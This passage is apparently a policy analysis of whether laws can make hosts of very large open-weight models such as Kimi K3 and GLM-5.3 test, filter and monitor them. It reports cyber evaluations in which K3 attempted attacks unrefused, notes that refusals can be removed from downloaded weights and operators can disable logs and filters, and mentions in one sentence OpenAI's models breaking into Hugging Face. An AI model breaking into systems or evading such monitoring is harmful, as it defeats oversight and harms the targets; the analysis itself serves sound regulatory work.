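A commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page estimates that a cluster of 16 Sparks would cost about $100,000, including network equipment, and that a set of used data-centre GPUs would cost $350,000 or more. Another commenter in the same discussion puts the list price of a new H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so 32 would cost $800,000 to $960,000. The Sparks are cheaper partly because their memory is slow. Willison gives their memory bandwidth as 273 GB per second, so all 16 could produce at most about 31 tokens per second for one user.

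Others shrink the model. MindStudio describes four Apple Mac Studios, each with 512 GB of memory, running a version of K3 quantised to about 817 GB. They generated 14.7 tokens per second, roughly reading speed, and processed prompts at 238 tokens per second, so the reply to a 100,000-token prompt would take seven minutes to begin. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a cheaper machine, a workstation with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two gaming GPUs, running a version with roughly 2 bits per weight.

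How much a slow machine matters depends on the task. An AI agent working through a software project might produce a million tokens, which would take almost three days on a workstation that generates four tokens per second, 19 hours on the Macs and less than three hours on Openzeka's server. The workstation is too slow for a cyberattack that needs many agents working in parallel, but a person who wants one set of laboratory instructions can leave it running overnight.

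Shrinking K3 also makes it less capable. Quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 often reduces its ability only slightly, but K3 already uses 4 bits at its full size of 1.56 TB. The cloud firm Yotta Labs (2026) answers "mostly no" to the question of whether users can quantise it further. The 817 GB version averages about 2.3 bits per weight. A speed test doesn't measure how much ability that version has lost, and the loss may be uneven. The model might still chat fluently but make more mistakes in a long technical procedure. A regulator who wanted to know whether a dangerous ability survives at 2 bits would have to test the shrunken version separately.

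Models with a trillion parameters are already much easier to run. According to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*, a version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 with 1.8 bits per weight needs about 240 GB and fits on one 512 GB Mac. Tenten also cites a December 2025 test in which hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling ran Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, on four Macs at about 28 tokens per second, using less than 500 watts.

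The first premise therefore holds for most people and small businesses, as long as they want the full model at a comfortable speed. It fails for anyone who can spend $100,000 or is willing to accept a slower, less accurate version on a workstation.

### How long the barrier lasts

Over time, a given level of performance requires less hardware, because developers learn to achieve it with smaller models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) collects several estimates of the related fall in cost. Stanford's AI Index found that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At the slowest of these rates, the price halves about every four months.

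Memory needs probably fall more slowly than hosts' prices. Hosts can cut prices through better batching, which does not help a lone user, or by switching to sparser models, which read less per token but can still take up as much memory. Cheaper hardware will not close the gap quickly either. Gomes cites a decline in hardware costs of about 30% a year, at which rate the $100,000 cluster would take more than six years to fall to $10,000. Home users who want K3's capabilities will therefore depend mainly on smaller models that match them.

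The wait for such a model can be worked out as follows:

months = halving time × log₂(1,560 GB ÷ memory available)

The memory needed for K3's abilities must halve 1.6 times to fit into 512 GB and 3.6 times to fit into 128 GB. The halving times in this table are illustrative because the price estimates do not measure memory.

| Memory available | If the need halves every 6 months | If the need halves every 12 months |
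|---|---|---|
| 512 GB, a large Mac Studio | 10 months | 19 months |
| 128 GB, one DGX Spark | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from K3's release, these dates range from May 2027 to early 2030. The real wait would be somewhat longer because the computer also needs memory for the conversation and its other software. Speed would be less of a problem than memory. If the smaller model read about 9% of its weights per token, as K3 does, one DGX Spark could run it at up to 24 tokens per second.

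For people with more money, the lag is already only a few months, much shorter than the table gives for a single desktop computer. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes Kimi K2 Thinking as a match for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, four months before Geerling's test on the four Macs. Baseten has an interest in praising a model it sells, and models that match on benchmarks can still differ on other tasks.

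The largest open models keep growing. Moonshot went from a trillion parameters with Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion with K3 a year later, doubling about every eight months. Baseten ran Kimi K2 Thinking on a single server with eight B200s, but K3 is 25 GB too large for that kind of server. Another year of such growth would produce a model of about 4.4 TB. Under the same assumptions, it would take between 31 and 61 months for a model with the same abilities to fit on a 128 GB machine, so the newest models would be moving further out of reach of home users. Growth is not steady, however, as K3.1 Pro shows.

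Whether this helps a regulator depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to check each new generation of the most capable models, hosts will stay important as long as those models keep growing. If it is to contain one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pandemic virus, the hardware barrier only delays its spread. The smaller model that eventually has this ability would fail the same test, but by then people could run it without a host. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Training* that compressing models to run on consumer hardware moves the chokepoint, and that commercial providers' controls lose their force when people run models locally.

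A delay of one to four years could help against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. It would help less in biology if Amodei is right that defences there would take years even in the best case. In both fields, the delay restrains only people who cannot buy a cluster or rent one for a few hours.

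## Who hosts open models and how much use passes through them

The second premise is that most use of the largest open models passes through hosts that a state can reach. A model can have many hosted users and still be largely out of a government's reach, so the premise contains two claims. Let *h* be the share of a model's use that goes through any host, and *j* the share of that hosted use at companies under the duty. The *s* in the earlier formula is then

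*s* = *h* × *j*

Suppose hosts handle 90% of the use of a Chinese model (*h* = 0.9), but half of that hosted use runs on the developer's own servers in China (so *j* is at most 0.5). An American duty would then cover at most 45% of the model's use. The cost of hardware is a reason to expect a high *h* for Kimi K3, while *j* depends on who the hosts are and where they are based.

### The companies that run the models

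Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell access to a catalogue of models, through Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex AI respectively. The large clouds are still the main route by which developers like Moonshot reach business customers, according to Outlook Business's summary of an August 2026 Reuters report. One reason is that a company that already rents storage from Microsoft can add a model to the same bill and manage it with the same staff accounts.

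Specialist hosts, such as the American companies Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, make inference their main business. Another specialist, DeepInfra, raised $107 million in its latest funding round and offers K3 through public and private endpoints, according to DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026).

Specialist providers also run models that the large clouds offer. K3 reached Microsoft Foundry's customers three days after Moonshot published the weights, but Fireworks runs it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference software and the dedicated capacity. Fireworks serves more than 20 open models this way. Either company could cut off Foundry customers' access to K3, so a law that puts a duty on "the host" must specify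 which company it covers.

Developers also host their own models, but some cannot meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that American export controls had left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Moonshot could use other companies' existing capacity by publishing the weights. This gives foreign hosts some power over Moonshot, which needs them to reach customers it cannot serve itself.

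Routers make the hosts nearly interchangeable. OpenRouter, for example, was already offering Kimi K3 from seven providers on the day the model's weights came out (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

### What a count of 16 hosts means

In November 2026, at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, offered DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). The paper links to a list of hosts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, cheaper model, so fewer companies may be able to host a model as large as K3.

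Sixteen hosts are few enough for a regulator to contact individually, whereas it could never find everyone who has downloaded the weights. But the count does not measure how concentrated the market is. If the hosts had equal shares, each would have about 6% of hosted use. If one had 70% and the other fifteen had 2% each, a duty on that one company would cover most hosted use.

A duty that reaches only some hosts might not cover their customers' use for long. If a host drops a model, its customers have fifteen others to choose from. Many hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI made standard, as Fireworks does on Foundry, so a customer can often switch by changing a web address and an access key, and a router can switch automatically. The number of hosts outside the duty therefore matters more than the number inside it. If the duty reached 15 of the 16 hosts, the last one could try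 to serve everybody, though its main difficulty would be finding enough servers, particularly for a model of K3's size.

"Outside China" is also a wider category than "in the United States". A European host would be counted but might have no American staff or assets. American companies still dominate the supply of cloud computing and AI chips. Feldgoise and colleagues write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market and that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centres. Many hosts rent their machines in American-owned data centres, so American law might reach a foreign host through the data centre's owner. But the cloud market figure covers all cloud services, from email storage to payroll databases, and is not an estimate of *j* for open models.

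### How much of the use is hosted

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) states that language models reach users "predominantly through cloud APIs", meaning that users' software sends requests to a provider's servers. The paper cites earlier research for this and does not measure it. The statement covers language models in general, including closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, which users cannot host themselves, so it could be true even if most use of open models took place on people's own machines.

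Analysts in the Reuters report expected few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing costs. The hardware figures are consistent with this, but those few users could still account for a lot of use. Four kinds of data might help to determine how much of K3's use is self-hosted.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens passing through the router, by model | Direct contracts with hosts, and all self-hosting |
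| Hugging Face | Downloads of a model's files | What people do with the files, and copies they make themselves |
| llama.cpp, software for running models locally | Downloads of the program, by type of hardware | Which models people run, and how much |
| Congressional document requests | The records of a few named companies | Every other company |

OpenRouter's data can show which open models are popular among its own customers, but not what share of all open-model use is hosted, because everything that passes through OpenRouter is hosted. Its volumes are large. In February 2026 it listed a free model called Pony Alpha without naming the developer, and the blog post *GLM-5* reports that the model processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. Offering the model for free certainly increased its use.

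That figure gives some idea of how much self-hosting it would take to rival hosted use. The home workstation that runs a shrunken K3 at four tokens per second could produce about 350,000 tokens a day running nonstop, so matching 40 billion would take roughly 116,000 of them. Openzeka's server with eight B300s, at 1,759 tokens per second, could produce about 152 million a day, as much as about 440 workstations. It would take 263 such servers to reach 40 billion. Both counts are too high, since OpenRouter's total presumably includes users' input, which machines process much faster than they generate output.

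Hobbyists therefore hardly affect *h* when use is measured in tokens. Companies that run models on their own or rented servers could affect it a great deal, but little of their use appears in public data. A bank with ten servers for internal use does not appear in OpenRouter's figures, and its download on Hugging Face looks the same as one by a student who never runs the model.

Download counts are hard to interpret because Together AI can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every time it restarts. The counts are more useful for comparing models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as K3. noze's *GLM-5.3* records 94,403 downloads of the original by 2 September 2026, eight days after its release, and 74,544 downloads of a single family of quantised (compressed) versions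 in the format that llama.cpp uses. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had 441,348 downloads. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantised versions. Many people evidently want to run a model of this size themselves, even if some find their computers too slow. The share of use that passes through hosts is probably lower for GLM-5.3 than for K3, and lower still for Flash.

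Lee and colleagues collected download data for llama.cpp. Other popular programs for running models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio, are built on it. Versions for NVIDIA's GPUs made up 24.3% of downloads, those for Apple's chips 8.7% and those for Huawei's 6.3%. Apple has almost no presence in the market for cloud GPUs, so its share suggests real demand for running models on personal machines. But most of those machines are far too small for a frontier-scale model, and the researchers call downloads an imperfect proxy for use.

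The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation in November 2026. They requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and consulted AI developers and security executives. They found first that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track". Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

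A survey would run into the same problem. The insurance clerk's employer might report using no Chinese models if the maker of its document-review application never mentioned one. Use that is hard to track may still go through a host. Together AI names Cursor among the companies whose traffic it serves, so a model inside a coding tool can run on a host's machines without the programmer knowing about it. The chairmen's finding is a reason to distrust any precise figure for the hosted share, but it does not show whether the true figure is high or low.

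These sources don't provide enough evidence to estimate *h*. Hosts probably handle most use of K3 by individuals and small firms because of the hardware it requires. It is unclear whether hosts also handle most use by large companies, which have enough users to make self-hosting affordable.

### The Kimi K3 licence as a test

Moonshot has already tried to impose a duty on hosts. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. The K3 licence went much further. It requires companies that sell model access to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if they and their affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

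The threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, including income unrelated to K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff owes nothing.

A host that ignored the licence could have had a working model within hours, but several made agreements anyway.

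| Company | When | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chinasoft International | July 2026 | Revenue share, details undisclosed |
| Together AI | 29 July | Partnership covering K3 and all later open models from Moonshot |
| Amazon Bedrock | September | Revenue share based on use |
| Alibaba Cloud | By September | Similar to Amazon's |

The large American clouds took longer than the specialists to offer K3. In August, Moonshot was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft and Google and asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, about the same as it had offered other large customers. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had yet to settle how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data, and how Moonshot could audit the number of tokens sold. On 21 September, *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, in the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, reported that Amazon had added K3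 to Bedrock and that the revenue share had taken effect. Moonshot was still pursuing similar deals with other foreign clouds.

Amazon left a popular Moonshot model out of its catalogue for about eight weeks after the weights were released. The licence was probably one reason. Another may have been that Treasury Secretary Bessent had said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Microsoft's customers could use the model without waiting for a deal between Microsoft and Moonshot, because Fireworks served it through Foundry.

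Prices also suggest that hosts took the licence seriously. Most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A commenter on K3's Hugging Face page blames the licence, arguing that hosts have little room to compete if they all need Moonshot's permission. This is plausible, because if Moonshot took a 30% share, a host would keep $10.50 of the $15. After the cost of a busy rented server, about $8.50 by the earlier calculation, it would have $2 left. If it cut its price to $12, it would keep $8.40 and lose a little on every million tokens. Large hosts could go lower because they have lower costs and also earn money on input tokens. Hosts may also have just copied Moonshot's price in the first days, when demand exceeded supply.

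### The security review in the GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 instead says that companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if they sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. That revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. For everyone else, the licence is almost the same as the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do nearly anything with the software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence itself.

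The definition of a host is unusually careful, and a legislator could borrow much of its wording. It covers any business that gives others access to inference or further training with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, so it includes managed and dedicated endpoints. It excludes applications, which are finished products with the model built into particular features, and routers, which only pass requests to models hosted by someone else.

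The clause seems closer to a safety duty than Moonshot's. Z.ai had held back the weights because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai could in principle ask a cloud company how it detects customers who use the model for attacks. But the clause exempts every small host, and an attacker could use one of those, which suggests that preventing attacks is not the main aim. The investor Tunguz sees a commercial pattern in such clauses, in which developers let people experiment for free and require reviews and licences from hosts once they are large.

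An American cloud company might also hesitate to submit to the review because Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Amazon or Microsoft could face legal and political trouble for explaining its security arrangements to Z.ai.

### Why a royalty is easier to impose than a safety duty

The K3 agreements show that hosts can be bound to terms, at least by a developer they want to do business with. Hosts might not comply as readily with a safety rule.

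A host that signs with Moonshot gives up some of its income in exchange for being able to sell the model. Hosts have a stronger incentive to cheat on a rule against an untested model, because obeying it brings them no benefit and they lose their customers to any competitor that ignores it.

Moonshot also has leverage that a regulator lacks, because it gives Together AI each new model on release day and confirms that the model runs properly. A host that cheated could lose this advantage with the next model, which may be a more serious threat than a lawsuit. The legal basis for a lawsuit is debatable. Moonshot could claim that the host broke a contract by violating the files' terms of use, or that it infringed copyright by copying the files. The copyright claim is less certain because an automated process, not a human author, sets the values of the weights.

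Developers also have a financial reason to look for violations, since every unlicensed host costs them money. A public agency would need a budget and staff to do the same work. Moonshot also most wants to catch large companies with well-known brands and legal departments. For a safety rule, the most troublesome host might be a tiny, little-known one, which the K3 licence deliberately exempts.

In other respects, a state is in the stronger position. It can impose fines or bring criminal charges without proving that it lost money. It may also need less information. Moonshot has to know how many tokens Amazon sold, and the difficulty of auditing this was one of the obstacles in the talks. An inspector can look at the catalogue to see whether a managed endpoint offers a forbidden model under its own name.

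Moonshot's licence may make enforcement easier. A host that only downloads a model has no dealings with its developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit such downloads, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot, however, is plainly a transaction with a foreign company, which sanctions and other trade powers can block. This approach would work only against foreign developers that require contracts. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that DeepSeek switched from its own licence to the MIT licence with its R1 model, and that many Chinese developers adopted the permissive MIT or Apache licences in 2025. Hosts can sell models under these licences without signing a contract with the developer.

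### What hosts check before they list a model

Hosts test models before offering them, mainly to check that they run properly. Together AI (2026) announced that Moonshot had validated K3's quality and performance on Together's servers, but did not mention a safety test. According to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*, Moonshot released a set of tests with an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, to verify that hosts were running it correctly. A host that compresses a model too far or sets up its software badly will make the model look worse than it is, which could hurt the developer's reputation.

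These checks show that a developer and a host can agree on a standard test and apply it before launch, but the developer is the one inspecting the host. A testing requirement for dangerous capabilities would need someone to inspect the developer's work, and hosts have mostly avoided that role. Microsoft leaves the safety evaluation of such models to its customers. On its *Kimi K3* page, which offers a trial endpoint, NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model and refers readers to Moonshot's description.

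A host may sell access to a model even when it knows the model has a dangerous ability. Featherless AI's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026) advertises the model as excelling at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, an ability that might cause a model to fail a government test. It offers the model for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Security teams have legitimate uses for these skills, and the weights were already public when the listing went up.

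Routers can be even less strict about what they tell their customers. Like Pony Alpha, GLM-5.3-Flash was offered on OpenRouter without its developer's name. It first appeared there and on other platforms as "Ox Alpha", and was popular before Z.ai confirmed what it was. OpenRouter may well have known, but customers who wanted to avoid untested or Chinese models had no way to tell whether this was one.

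The conditions that hosts pass on to customers can be just as commercial. Databricks, an American data company that sells access to Kimi models, forbids customers to use them to build or improve a competing AI system, or to remove Moonshot's notices and attribution. Both prohibitions protect Moonshot's business, and Databricks makes customers responsible for following these terms. A host whose terms forbid cyberattacks or weapons work has to monitor how people use the model to enforce them. Together AI, however, promotes its K3 service partly by promising to retain no customer data.

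Speed is the other obstacle to voluntary vetting. Seven providers sold access to K3 on the day its weights came out. A launch partner may receive the files early, but no outside body could have examined the published version before these providers offered it. Together AI has gone further by committing to offer every open-weight model Moonshot releases in future, including those not yet trained.

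## What a host could be required to do

None of the seven hosts that offered Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 had to show that anyone had tested it for dangerous capabilities. The third premise is that lawmakers can write a workable duty for companies like these.

A law could control which models hosts serve. An allow-list rule would let them serve only models that had passed a test, while a deny-list rule would let them serve any model that an authority had not banned. It could also require each host to test a model itself or hire an auditor to do so. Other duties would govern how hosts serve models. A host might have to add safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring for misuse, or identify its customers, keep records and report suspicious use.

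| Duty | Who tests | Who pays | Trigger | Who faces the penalty | If the developer does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | A public agency or licensed auditor | Taxpayers, or hosts through a fee | A host wants to offer a model above a set threshold | A host that serves an unlisted model | The tester downloads the weights while hosts wait |
| Deny-list | A public agency | Taxpayers | The agency names a model | A host that keeps serving it after notice | The tester downloads the weights while hosts serve the model |
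| Testing by the host | The host, or an auditor it hires | The host | The same as for an allow-list | A host without a valid report, or an auditor that falsifies one | The host tests the copy it already has |
| Safeguards | Nobody tests the model, but inspectors can test the filters | The host | A host serves a model above the threshold | A host whose safeguards are missing or do not work | No difference |
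| Identification and records | Nobody | The host | A customer opens an account or passes a level of use | A host that fails to check or report, or a customer who lies | No difference |

### Testing a model without its developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a clear example of testing without the developer's help. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, rather than through Z.ai's service or a commercial host, where results could have differed, especially on safeguards. It checked its set-up by repeating two of Z.ai's published benchmark results. The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, but it gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the final version took at least a month.

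A tester working without the developer's help may underestimate a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Z.ai had published that advice, but a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could withhold such advice.

The evaluation of Kimi K3, which CAISI carried out with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was faster and narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and four days before it published the weights. The evaluators probably used a hosted copy, since they write that K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

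One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

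The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a real company would be harder to break into. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

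Neither institute set a standard for passing, so whether K3 would have passed depends on the standard chosen. It would pass if the limit were the ability of the best closed models. It could fail if the limit were any ability to take over a weakly defended network without human help, and it would clearly fail if models had to refuse to build attacks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no commonly adopted standard for when a developer can safely publish an advanced model's weights. A numerical limit would also need a margin for error. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so under a 23% limit it would have passed in CAISI's report but failed in the joint one.

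There is even less evidence on biology, which the K3 assessment did not cover. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A rule meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons would need a test of whether their answers are correct.

CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, although people who download a model can remove them. Testing it this way makes sense for a managed endpoint, where customers cannot change the weights. On a dedicated endpoint, customers upload their own version, so a fair test would include a copy with the refusals removed.

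Private companies can also do this testing. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 through three sets of cyber tests, from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

### Kimi K3 under each rule

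Suppose a tester downloads K3's weights on 27 July and needs 30 days to test the model, about as long as CAISI took with GLM-5.2. The result would arrive on 26 August.

| Duty | Hosted access begins | If K3 fails | If nobody tests K3 | Who can use it through a host before 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 26 August, if K3 passes | It never begins | It never begins | Nobody |
| Deny-list | 27 July | It ends on 26 August | It continues | Everyone |
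| Testing by the host | 26 August at the earliest | It never begins | It never begins | Nobody |
| Safeguards | 27 July, if the filters are ready | It continues, with filters | It continues, with filters | Everyone, for uses that the filters allow |
| Identification and records | 27 July | It continues, with records | It continues, with records | Customers who have proved their identity |

The dates apply only to hosts covered by the duty. Under every rule, people could still run K3 themselves or use a foreign host, though Moonshot's own service was closed to new subscribers at first.

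An allow-list would mainly have inconvenienced lawful small customers in its first month. The insurance clerk's application would have had to use another model until 26 August, while anyone with about $310 could have rented machines on 28 July and used K3 for an afternoon. Amazon would have lost nothing, since it did not offer K3 until September. But if K3 had failed testing, the rule would have kept it out of regulated catalogues from the start, and no business would have built a product on it.

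With a deny-list, nobody waits to use a model, but if the model then fails its test, an attacker has had 30 days of cheap, fast access to it, and lawful customers have to replace it at short notice. The rule also depends on an agency choosing to test the model and being willing to publish a bad result. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. During that delay, R1 would have remained available under a deny-list and unavailable under an allow-list, whatever the results were.

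A short waiting period could combine the two rules. Hosts would hold a new model back for seven days while the agency ran a quick screening test, then serve it unless the agency ordered a full test. K3 would have become available from hosts on 3 August if the screening had raised no concern. The joint assessment shows that evaluators can get useful cyber results in a week, though biology tests might take longer.

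An allow-list also gives developers a reason to cooperate. If Moonshot had handed over the weights on 27 June, the test would have finished on 27 July and hosts could have started serving the model on the day of publication. American law cannot force Moonshot to hand over weights early, but Moonshot might do so because it needs foreign hosts.

Both rules that require a test before launch need a trigger that works before anyone knows what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 training operations would be a poor trigger. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so K3, with 104 billion active weights, would cross the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens. That is several times what developers have reported for earlier open models, and a foreign developer need not disclose how many tokens it used. Ansari adds that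 developers can stay under such a threshold and make up for the lost capability at inference, by letting the model reason for longer or try repeatedly. File size is a cruder trigger but more practical, because anyone can see it, and it could determine which models go through the quick screening.

If hosts must commission their own tests, they can start as early as under an allow-list only if enough testers are available. If all seven of K3's first hosts commissioned separate tests and auditors could run two at a time, two hosts could start on 26 August, two on 25 September, two on 25 October and the last on 24 November, even though all seven tests would cover the same weights.

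Hosts would also choose and pay the auditors who evaluate the models they want to sell. Sexton warns that private auditors paid by AI laboratories could become rubber stamps, and hosts have a similar interest in quick approval. An agency could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditor and paying it from a common fund, but the duty would then nearly be an allow-list with private testers.

### Controlling the service instead of the catalogue

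A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up controls that a host can restore for its own customers, without waiting for the model to be tested. UK AISI lists four of these controls: detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model.

Hosts already add controls to other companies' models. Google offers Anthropic's models through its cloud, and Ansari reports that it checks images there for child abuse material with its own classifier, separately from Anthropic's filters. For certain advanced models, Google also keeps prompts and replies for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. An external filter like Google's classifier can keep working after someone has trained an open model not to refuse requests, because the filter does not depend on the model's weights.

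However, a filter has to recognise harmful work that looks ordinary. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it ten technical tasks in building attacks. Security staff do the same kind of work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the site's staff asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but its safeguards blocked them because the request looked like hacking. They then used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. A strict filtering duty would therefore need an exception for verified defenders, and the host would again have to establish who the customer is.

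The law would also have to define a filter. Amazon sells one that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers must choose to call, and Google lets customers set the strictness for four kinds of harm. If hosts only had to offer filtering, an attacker could leave it off. A stricter rule could require hosts to block a minimum share of an inspector's test requests. Penalties should depend on the results of such tests and on how quickly hosts fix failures, since no filter catches everything and a fine for every harmful reply would drive hosts out of the business.

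Identification and record-keeping would do more to catch attackers than to stop them. It is also hard to decide how much use should trigger a check. Each attempt at the simulated corporate attack could use up to 100 million tokens, costing between $300 and $1,500 at Moonshot's prices. Many ordinary businesses spend more than that, so a threshold high enough to spare them would also miss the attacker. Checking every customer above a small free allowance would be more effective but would burden many harmless people.

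Hosts may not keep logs long enough for investigators. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers, and that Google keeps them for 90 days by default. An investigator who learned of an attack after four months would probably find no records. Longer retention would conflict with promises to keep no customer data, such as Together AI's. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A law could require hosts to keep identities and token counts for a long time but prompts only briefly, or only after a warning sign.

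The Trump administration has considered a much lighter duty, which would require companies that use Chinese models to disclose this publicly, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Just Security considers labels meaningless without published evaluations. A customer who learns that an application uses K3 still does not know whether K3 is dangerous, and the requirement would not cover untested models from other countries.

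### Which controls already exist

Much of the technology for these duties is already in use. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms that operate at the inference stage: six that monitor use, seven that verify claims about it and seven that enforce limits. Ansari rated each for readiness on a four-point scale, relying on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, Amazon:

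1. A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
2. The technology exists but needs two or three years of further work.
3. Important parts are missing and need five to ten years of research.
4. The mechanism exists only as an idea.

Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating. They include counting each customer's tokens, linking requests to accounts, restricting access, filtering output, limiting how fast a customer can use a model, and cutting off a customer's service. Companies built most of these for billing, managing capacity and preventing abuse, so they exist without a law requiring them.

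A mechanism with the top rating may still be unready to become a legal duty. For example, a provider can link requests to an account without checking the customer's identity papers. Providers can publish reports of safety tests, but none signs the results cryptographically, so readers have to trust whoever wrote the report. The evidence also doesn't cover specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI, which may have fewer of these controls than Google or Amazon.

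Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against opponents with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a hostile user and against a hostile operator (the company or government that runs the model).

| Opponent's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
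| State-level | 3 | 0 |

Nearly all the mechanisms depend on the operator to run them honestly. A government that runs K3 on its own machines controls the logs and can turn off the filters, and no cloud company can stop it. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against such an operator. The other three give partial protection: secure hardware that proves which software is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on the rate of use. Forging a signature requires the signing key, which a state might be able to steal.

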